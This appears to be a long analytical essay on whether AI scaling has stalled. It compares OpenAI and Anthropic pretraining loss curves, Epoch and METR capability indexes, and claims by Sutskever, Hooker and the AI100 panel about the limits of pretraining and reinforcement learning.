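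If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, the series makes the later models look too weak compared with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It then understates progress between 2023 and 2024, which exaggerates both the plateau and the acceleration in 2026. Correcting for the 3 percent difference in this example would make the fall from March 2023 to February 2026 about 0.002 a month, and the later fall would be six times as fast instead of ten.

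The effect on GPT-4.5 is larger. On the new scale, GPT-3.5 would have a loss of 1.021 and GPT-4 a loss of 0.938, so the formula would predict a fall of 0.059 to 0.076. The actual fall would be 0.062, which is within that range. A hypothetical but realistic 3 percent difference in token count is enough to remove the whole shortfall. OpenAI could easily settle the question by counting the tokens in its test files with both tokenizers.

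Reporting loss in bits per byte would avoid the problem. When Microsoft published a figure for its own model, its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies may need to do this. Bits per byte is the total loss on a file, converted to bits, divided by the file's size in bytes. The result doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens, because the file's size in bytes stays the same.

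### Code as test data

Pachocki chose the internal codebase because OpenAI relies on it more than any other dataset to judge its pretraining. He concedes in a footnote that predicting code would be a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. The same problem may affect later models to a lesser degree. Raschka gives the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, loss on code would fall faster than loss on history books or medical papers, and some of the steep decline would come from the change in the mix.

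The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Scaling Paradox*, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but accepts it is possible.

The sample's small size probably can't explain the fall on its own. A small sample may be easier or harder than code in general, but that would shift all the models' results in roughly the same direction, because OpenAI tested them on the same files. Leakage is a more serious possibility, because programmers constantly copy and revise code. Later training data could include near-duplicates of files in the held-out snapshot, and a model trained on them would score too well. OpenAI has not reported any such leakage.

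With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same files, with the same tokenizer, and got 0.819. Suleyman placed this in the same range as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft trained MAI-2 itself, presumably without OpenAI's private code, yet its score is well below the 0.87 of OpenAI's models from early 2026. Leakage inside OpenAI therefore probably doesn't explain the first half of the fall. It could still explain the second half, from 0.82 to 0.76, though there is no specific evidence that it does.

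The learning-rate schedule also complicates comparisons of loss, because the small training steps at the end of a run lower the final figure. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a warning from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper. He says a company could evade limits on loss by changing this last phase, which would make its loss look worse without making the finished product any weaker. A company might also make the same change simply because it suits the reinforcement learning that follows. Two base models can therefore differ in loss for reasons that have little to do with how much they learned.

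### A break in loss without a break in capabilities

METR found no break in trend in February 2026 in either of two indexes that combine many benchmarks, Epoch AI's and its own. One might expect a break if OpenAI's base models began improving ten times as fast that month, since its finished models might then have improved faster too. In April 2024, OpenAI's loss was flat, but Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on Epoch AI's index began rising almost twice as fast that month.

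Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in December 2026. Models differ both in the quality of their base model and in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance in long chains of reasoning. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of output tokens in 2024 and 2025 and more from better base models in 2026, so that overall progress continued at a steady rate. Techkoll stresses that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its full reports.

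The hypothesis is reasonable, but so far the evidence doesn't favor it over Ord's suspicion, because a measurement artifact would also produce a sharp fall in loss without a matching change in capabilities. In support of the hypothesis, Pachocki says that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that they began producing groundbreaking results once the company moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. An accident of test files can't easily explain those results. However, the model also had newer reinforcement learning than its predecessors, so the improvement can't be attributed to the lower loss alone.

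### Anthropic's curve

A second company's data on different text is the best available check. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's losses back to its first model, in direct response to Pachocki. 机器之心 lists these values from his charts:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 |
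| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 |

The two companies used different datasets, so Anthropic's 0.24 is not better than OpenAI's 0.76. Only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

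Anthropic's curve also has a flat stretch, from June 2024 to February 2025, but it is much shorter. The three Sonnet models in it have the same loss, most likely because they shared a base. The loss fell by 0.063 in the 37 months from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, or 0.0017 a month, and by another 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. The second drop works out to 0.0026 a month if Fable 5.2 dates from September, as 机器之心 reports, or 0.0019 if it dates from November, when Anthropic announced it. Among released models, the loss therefore fell at most about 1.5 times as fast after April 2026 as before.

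Adding the internal models steepens the curve further. From Mythos Preview to the internal model of November, the loss fell by 0.0036 a month, about twice the earlier rate. But this compares models at different stages. The internal model of August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which customers got later. If Anthropic had also plotted its internal models from 2023 and 2024, they too would have appeared ahead of the released ones and shifted the earlier part of the curve. METR avoided a similar problem by leaving OpenAI's internal model out of its fit.

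Some acceleration may also have happened before April. The loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 in the 14 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, but the figures above don't show when in that period it fell. If the fall was concentrated in early 2026, the break would look sharper. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss does seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling beforehand.

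This continued improvement matters more to the 2024 claim than any acceleration does. If pretraining in general had hit a limit in late 2024, both curves should have gone flat and stayed flat until somebody found a way past it. Anthropic's base models kept improving at the old pace or somewhat faster, apart from eight months in which it built new models on an existing base. OpenAI's long plateau therefore looks more like the result of one company's decisions than a property of pretraining. Lower losses also still seem to make models more capable. Anthropic's November internal model scored 186.3 on AECI, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, although the two presumably differ in their later training as well.

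A deliberate delay may also cause a future flat stretch. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A pause in Anthropic's curve in early 2027 would result from that decision and would not be evidence about the returns to scaling.

### More compute or better methods?

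Both companies plotted loss against time, but a scaling law relates loss to compute, so neither chart can show whether the law still holds. Raschka, who reads OpenAI's figures as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, would still love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. If a company had only used more compute, its results on that plot would move right along the old curve, whereas better algorithms or data would put them below it.

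Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and another author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, supplied some of the missing information the day Kaplan's article appeared. He wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less.

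This number is surprisingly low, less than five times the compute of GPT-4, which was three years old when the first of these models came out. If the largest runs had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4 onward, they would have reached about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP by April 2026, at least 14 times as much as most of these models used. Mythos may be one of the exceptions. Draft announcements that leaked in March described it as larger than any Opus model and very expensive to run, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

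Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so quickly that these improvements now account for most of the growth in capabilities. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run, even if it put no limits on its own research. This matters to regulators because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for their strictest duties. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

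Some compute has moved to uses that this count leaves out. Kaplan says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A model trained on text that a larger model wrote benefits from the larger model's compute, but its own total doesn't include that compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that synthetic data doubles the total compute, so the count could easily be too low by a factor of two, though it is unlikely to be too low by a factor of 14.

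Pachocki explains OpenAI's curve differently. He attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the research, although he says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. He does not say how much of the fall came from research and how much from compute, so OpenAI may have raised its training compute a great deal in 2026 or, like Anthropic, only a little.

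The fall in loss is not evidence that the compute axis still follows its old trend, because algorithmic progress can hide a saturated axis. Both curves could look just as they do even if adding compute had stopped helping in 2024, provided researchers had found better methods every few months since. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, a developer would have to train models with one current recipe at several levels of compute and compare the losses. Companies do this routinely before large runs but haven't published the results.

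### Which version of the 2024 claim survives

The broadest version of the claim, that pretraining had reached its limit, was wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor were right to call it premature. OpenAI's loss fell about three times as much in nine months of 2026 as it had from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Even if half of that drop were an artifact, the rest would exceed the earlier gain. Anthropic's separate data also show continued improvement.

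Sutskever's December version of the forecast was about text, and he hedged it with the words "as we know it". Kaplan's account of rapid algorithmic progress and heavy spending on synthetic data suggests that pretraining has changed since 2024. That could count as confirming the forecast, but only by a standard that almost any improvement in the method would meet. The loss figures don't support the stronger claim that having only one internet would stop pretraining from improving.

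The evidence is much stronger for the claim that, in late 2024, training a much larger model improved results too little to justify the price, and that a company could gain more from reasoning training on a smaller base model. GPT-4.5's short life and OpenAI's return to weaker base models both support this. The claim applies only to that period, because by 2026 OpenAI was again investing in better base models. It also describes OpenAI better than Anthropic.

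It is still unclear whether a tenfold increase in compute brought much less improvement than the scaling law predicted. Of these claims, only this narrow technical one would count as saturation. GPT-4.5's loss fell by either half to two-thirds of the expected amount or the full amount, depending on a tokenizer correction of about 3 percent. OpenAI could answer the question using the training compute and losses in bits per byte of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which it already has.

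## Claims from 2025 and 2026 that scaling as a whole was over

The 2024 reports were about pretraining. From August 2025, people began to make the broader claim that scaling in general was over. Some meant that progress was slowing, others that increasing one input no longer brought worthwhile gains, and others that the whole method lacked something that more scaling would never provide.

### Four claims and what they cover

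OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many users found it disappointing. Within days Gary Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker what would happen if AI never got much better. These judgments were about the pace of progress, but many commentators went further and reasoned that if OpenAI's long-awaited flagship was only a little better, scaling must have stopped working.

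That November, Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He thought the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He repeated that pretraining data is finite, and said that a hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference, but he doubted it would transform everything. He was also unsure whether the growth of reinforcement learning should be called scaling. Companies reportedly use more compute for it than for pretraining, and Sutskever preferred to ask whether that is the most productive use of their compute.

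Sutskever's deeper complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and one who practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are an even more extreme version of the first. He later clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported. His claim is therefore about the paradigm and is compatible with any pace of progress.

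Sara Hooker, who worked at Google Brain and led a research lab at Cohere, now runs the start-up Adaption Labs. Hooker (2024), *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models now routinely outperform much larger ones. She went further in a February 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, saying that "scaling laws are broken now" and that the Transformer architecture was dead. But she also said that reinforcement learning and answering-time compute still brought good returns. She considers "just making the model bigger" finished, which is a claim about one axis, although her wording suggests the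 whole paradigm.

The fourth claim comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's conclusions from November 2026. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks it "is running into data and compute constraints" that are shifting the frontier toward reasoning and compute used while answering. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel means that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for the largest models costs too much.

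That headline is more dramatic than the panel's conclusion. The panel described scarcity and high cost on two axes and named other axes that developers were already using. It also called the recent pace of AI development unprecedented and wrote that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace holds. Hooker was one of the panel's 12 members, so her view and the panel's shouldn't be treated as independent.

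### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

A claim about overall progress needs a yardstick that lasts for years, but most benchmarks soon reach their ceilings, and weak models all score near zero on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this. They give each model one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, D, and another for its slope, a. An S-shaped curve connects them:

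score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.15, a model with a capability of 130 should score 18 percent, a model at 140 should score 50 percent, and one at 150 should score 82 percent. Another ten points of capability raise the score to 95 percent, and the ten after that raise it to 99 percent. Equal gains in capability therefore look like rapid progress in the middle of the score range and almost no progress near the top.

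Benchmarks can be compared if some models have been evaluated on more than one of them. If one model has been evaluated on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B place both models on the same scale, which also links A to C. The fitting procedure then estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores together. Ho and colleagues did this for about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, using existing results.

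The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 then scores 125.8. Ten points always mean the same change in the odds of success on a given benchmark, so it makes sense to compare the pace of one year with that of another. The scale doesn't measure whether ten points are worth as much to users at 150 as at 120. A single number also oversimplifies a model's abilities, as Ho and colleagues concede, and developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them better at other things.

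### The break in the trend

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI selected the 17 models that set a new record on the index, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines to these records, joined at a breakpoint, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the break. The lines fit best with the break at April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

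These figures are rough because they rest on only 17 data points. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of its data, 90 percent of the estimates for the earlier slope fell between 6 and 11 points a year, and for the later slope between 13 and 18. The ratio between the two ranged from 1.3 to 3.1, and the date of the break from March 2023 to August 2024. Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more parameters, so Epoch AI also compared them using two statistical criteria that penalize extra parameters. Two lines still did better in 90 percent of the resamples on the milder criterion and in about 80 percent on the stricter one. Epoch AI did not try a smooth curve, so the pace may have risen gradually with no real break.

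Whether progress sped up or slowed down matters more for the claims of 2025 than the exact shape of the curve. GPT-4 Turbo held the record in April 2024 with a score of 127. At the old pace, the record would have reached about 141 by November 2025, the month of Sutskever's interview. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 that month, so there was no sign of a slowdown on this index.

### METR's time horizon

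The other long-running yardstick uses human working time instead of benchmark scores. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long each one takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the tasks in the original study, which ranged from 66 that take 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR fits a curve of each model's success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work rather than the model's speed, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

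A 50 percent success rate is low for most practical purposes. In METR's original study, time horizons at an 80 percent success rate were about one-fifth as long as those at 50 percent.

METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI applied its two-line method to these data and found that growth became 40 percent faster after October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The ECI also sped up, by a larger amount and half a year earlier. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and the estimated pace rose again. *METR Time Horizons* put it at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would fall back in 2026 or 2027. Understanding AI gives a horizon of 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months later. Seven-month doubling would have given about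 5.4 hours.

The longest horizons are also the least certain. In Epoch AI's copy of the data, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. Few of the tasks are long enough to challenge such a model, so this measure is also approaching saturation.

### GPT-5 and the trouble with judging by one release

Epoch AI compared the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It was nearly impossible to compare them directly on benchmarks, because newer models scored close to the maximum on most tests that GPT-3 could do at all. So Epoch AI made a subjective selection of tests that people cared about in each period, and found dramatic gains in both. Time horizon measurements exist for all three models. The doubling times in the last row are based on the models' release dates.

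| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 33.5 months | 29 months |
| Increase in training compute | About 68-fold | About 3-fold |
| Increase in time horizon | 36-fold | 25-fold |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 6.5 months | 6.2 months |

The second advance was smaller but took less time, so the pace was about the same. The ECI gives a similar result. If OpenAI had kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated for the years before 2024, GPT-5 would have scored between 140 and 152. It scored 150, near the top of that range.

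People were disappointed partly because OpenAI had kept releasing improvements before GPT-5. Its reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, had an ECI of 147 and a time horizon of 91 minutes. Four months later, GPT-5 reached an ECI of 150 and a time horizon of 137 minutes. People who followed AI closely compared the new model with o3, but GPT-5's version number led them to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5 also relied on software that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. This software broke down for part of the first day, and Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem much dumber.

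Even a perfect launch would have been weak evidence. At 15.5 points a year, the ECI should rise by about 5 points in four months, but the uncertainty interval for o3 alone, from 143.9 to 148.9, is also 5 points wide. A single release can score several points above or below the trend from measurement error alone.

The compute figures are a stronger reason not to treat GPT-5 as a test of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 used roughly 2 × 10^26 by Karpathy's rule of thumb, which is the top of that range, and Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had used less. Since OpenAI had apparently reduced training compute, even a complete failure of GPT-5 would have left the returns to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute as uncertain as before.

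A finished product reflects decisions about size, training, price and speed, and outsiders see only the combined result. A single release, whether disappointing or spectacular, therefore doesn't establish that progress has slowed or accelerated. To judge that, outsiders would need a series of models, preferably from more than one company, and information about the inputs that went into them.

### Do small models overtake large ones?

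Hooker's evidence consists of pairs of models in which the smaller one beats the larger. Dubach cites two of them in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*: Meta's Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard and found that such results were systematic. Llama 3 also scores higher than Falcon on the ECI, 116.6 to 111.3, though the intervals are wide and overlap.

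But the models in each pair differ in training data as well as size. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, using nearly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. BLOOM was trained on about 2 tokens per parameter, a tenth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends, and is a typical example of a model too large for its data.

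Llama 3's later release accounts for much of the rest. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, the seven months between Falcon 180B and Llama 3 should have reduced it by a factor of about three. Falcon also seems to have been weak for its time, since Meta's earlier Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and less than a quarter of the compute, scored slightly higher. When a new small model beats an old large one, it shows that training methods have improved, but not how much better the new model would have been at a larger size.

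For that, one needs models of different sizes from the same developer and the same period. Meta's Llama 3.1 came in three sizes, all trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

| Parameters | ECI |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | 115.5 |
| 70 billion | 125.1 |
| 405 billion | 127.7 |

Each larger model scored higher, contrary to the slogan, but the gains shrank. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 9.6 points, and going from 70 to 405 billion added only 2.7. That is about 10 points per tenfold increase in size for the first step and 3.5 for the second. The intervals are too wide to rely much on the exact numbers, and the Chinchilla formula predicts a slowdown when a developer increases model size without increasing the amount of training text. Still, the smaller gain was a good reason to hesitate before paying for the largest version, and this is the best-supported part of Hooker's argument.

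She is also right that compute predicts performance poorly across developers. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scores 13.5 points higher. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, over seven times as much as GPT-5, but scores 147.4 to GPT-5's 150. This is a problem for regulators who rely on compute thresholds, the subject of her 2024 essay. But it doesn't contradict scaling laws, which describe what happens when one developer raises compute with one recipe.

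In the interview, Hooker disagreed with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that pretraining still brings gains. But her reason concerned what companies would choose to buy. She said nobody would make their model four times larger in the next year, "even if you're still seeing some gains". Two months later Anthropic previewed the reportedly larger Claude Mythos, but the company hasn't published parameter counts, so her forecast can't be checked. Pretraining losses at OpenAI and Anthropic kept falling after the interview, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scaling laws have broken, although better methods may explain much of the decline.

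### Progress in 2026

By November 2026, a year after Sutskever's interview, it was possible to test roughly whether progress had slowed. On Epoch AI's index, adding the trend's 15.5 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 gives an expected record of about 170. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, but the two scales differ. GPT-4.5 and o3 are 12 points apart on AECI and less than 10 on Epoch AI's index. If AECI stretches the whole upper part of the scale by that much, Fable 5.2 would score about 171 on the original, almost exactly on the trend. This conversion is crude because it relies on one pair of models, but neither figure suggests a slowdown.

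METR investigated the question from inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR adds that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. AECI scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The baseline period falls almost entirely after the April 2024 break, so progress across the industry was already fast.

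There are reasons to doubt the exact size of the speed-up. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth in the baseline years may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had earlier put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it added newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Thezvi notes that the public models alone could show a single step up at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. In METR's favor, its team had not expected to find much acceleration, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its work.

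One of METR's findings partly supports the people who said that scaling was over. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports. METR attributed most of the acceleration, very roughly 80 percent by Infobae's account, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If so, the extra progress came from better research, which is closer to Sutskever's age of research than to just buying more chips. But compute was still growing, and the finding explains only the acceleration. The progress that Anthropic would have made at its old pace may have depended on compute as much as ever.

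METR's report also conflicts with the AI100 panel's. Five days before the panel wrote of constraints on data and compute, METR reported no sign of a significant bottleneck in data, compute or algorithms that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in this conclusion. Its report is still the better guide to Anthropic's progress over that year, because METR had access to the company's internal data. The panel may be right about universities and smaller companies that can't afford the largest training runs, and its prediction of smarter algorithms and longer reasoning fits what Anthropic has described.

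The panel's other complaint, that AI "is not yet paying its way", is about money. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Costs could have grown even faster, so the panel may still be right about returns, but neither revenue nor returns can establish whether an axis is saturated.

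Ten days after the AI100 report appeared, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so the model can't have copied the answer from its training text. The proof is strong evidence against the idea, common after GPT-5, that language models had roughly reached their final level. A single result is less useful for estimating the pace of improvement.

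### Learning efficiency and generality

A defender of Sutskever can accept all of this, because he predicted that scores would keep rising. In 2025 he was already puzzled that models did so well on hard tests yet could introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He suggested that companies design reinforcement-learning tasks with public benchmarks in mind, so models become excellent at whatever the benchmarks contain. If he is right, scores on well-specified tasks should rise. Second Thoughts gives an older example of the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

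The reply is sound but incomplete. The ECI, AECI and time horizons measure what a finished model can do, and they include little of the work that is hard to grade. They don't measure how much practice the model needed, which is the subject of Sutskever's claim about learning. A 15-year-old has heard and read perhaps 100 to 200 million words, and Llama 3 was trained on roughly 100,000 times as much text. Kim and colleagues' best recipe reduced the text a small model needed about fivefold, and closing the gap would take seven such improvements in a row. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since the teenager also learns by seeing and doing and knows far fewer facts. Evolution may have helped as well, although Sutskever points out that it can't have prepared people for mathematics or programming, which are too recent.

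But a claim that something important is missing needs to come with a way to test it, and Sutskever has published neither a measure nor a date. He told Patel that he had opinions about the missing principle but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. He also still has the commercial interest he had in 2024. His company had raised $3 billion, and he argued that this was enough because proving a new idea does not require the greatest possible scale. Hooker's company likewise sells an alternative to ever larger models. These interests are a reason to ask for a test, though they don't make either person wrong.

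Researchers could measure learning efficiency directly by inventing a skill that appears nowhere in the training data, such as a new programming language or game. They would give people and models the same instructions and practice, and count how many examples each needs to reach a fixed level. Sutskever would be wrong about the paradigm if successive models, built by the current method, needed fewer and fewer examples until they matched people, but he would have strong support if the count hardly changed over several generations while benchmark scores kept rising.

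Testing whether the gains from reinforcement learning generalize requires a different experiment, in which a developer trains a model on some kinds of task, leaves other kinds out completely, and compares the gains on both. If training raised the success rate on the practiced tasks from 40 to 80 percent, a rise from 40 to 70 percent on the omitted tasks would mean that most of the learning had transferred. A rise to only 45 percent would suggest that little had, as in Sutskever's analogy of the overtrained student. The developer has to choose the omitted tasks before training starts, because otherwise it could pick the ones that happened to improve.

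Hooker hopes for models that keep learning after release, which suggests a third measurement. She objects that a released model stops improving while its makers work on the next one, unlike a graduate, who keeps learning at work. A company could put one model into an unfamiliar job for six months and record whether its error rate falls as a new employee's would. If today's models can do this by keeping notes and rereading them, without changing their parameters, then the present paradigm already provides more of what she wants than she acknowledges.

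Nobody has tried the hundredfold increase that Sutskever doubted, either. A hundred times GPT-5's estimated compute would be about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, and most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26. The fast progress of 2026 isn't evidence for or against his prediction, because developers made that progress without scaling compute that far.

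## Reinforcement learning and answering-time compute: ceilings predicted for the newer axes

Much of AI's recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and answering-time compute, the two axes that OpenAI opened with o1 in 2024. By October 2025, researchers had published three separate arguments that these axes would also hit limits.

### How o1 added two axes

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model generates several answers to the same problem and a program scores each one, for instance by running the code against tests. A widely used method called GRPO compares each score with the group's average, then makes above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

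A problem is therefore useful only while it is neither too easy nor too hard. Suppose the model writes a group of 16 answers to each problem. If it succeeds half the time, almost every group contains both successes and failures. At a success rate of 1 percent, all 16 answers are wrong in 85 percent of groups, and at 99 percent, all 16 are right just as often. Developers have to keep supplying harder problems as the model improves.

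This training rewards anything that leads to a correct answer, including writing out intermediate steps, checking them and starting again after a mistake. Models learned to do this at length, so reinforcement learning made answering-time compute a second axis to scale. The base model already had to reason a little. Pachocki writes in OpenAI's essay that GPT-4 could use chains of thought productively, and that this led to reasoning models.

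In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) points out that training had become very expensive while a question to ChatGPT without reasoning cost less than a penny, which left plenty of room to spend more on computing each answer. Brown had earlier worked on poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University. One of them, Claudico, lost to four top professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015. A successor, Libratus, did much more of its computing during play and beat top professionals in 2017.

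Reinforcement learning was cheap at first. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o in science and mathematics to a new training method, since OpenAI hadn't used much more training compute. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* estimates that the reinforcement-learning stage for DeepSeek's R1, an openly published model about as good as o1, cost only around $1 million, while pretraining a leading model often cost tens of millions. Epoch AI expected much better results once companies raised these reinforcement-learning budgets by a few more factors of ten.

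### Progress at an unchanged pretraining loss

The clearest evidence that these axes can pay while pretraining stands still comes from Kaplan's article of December 2026. It sets pretraining loss beside AECI scores. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
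| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved version | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within a company. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's score rose 22 points in 11 months while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model but scored 12 points below o3. Kaplan writes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Someone who judged OpenAI's progress by loss alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 first and seen almost no progress among the other three models.

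These figures also allow a rough comparison of the gains from a tenfold increase in compute on each axis. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, and the score rose by 6.5 points. By Karpathy's rule of thumb, GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, whose base model was about as good as GPT-4's. The tenfold increase in pretraining apparently raised the score somewhat more, but it also cost far more, because pretraining was already the expensive part. The comparison rests on only one pair of models for each axis, and OpenAI surely improved other things between them.

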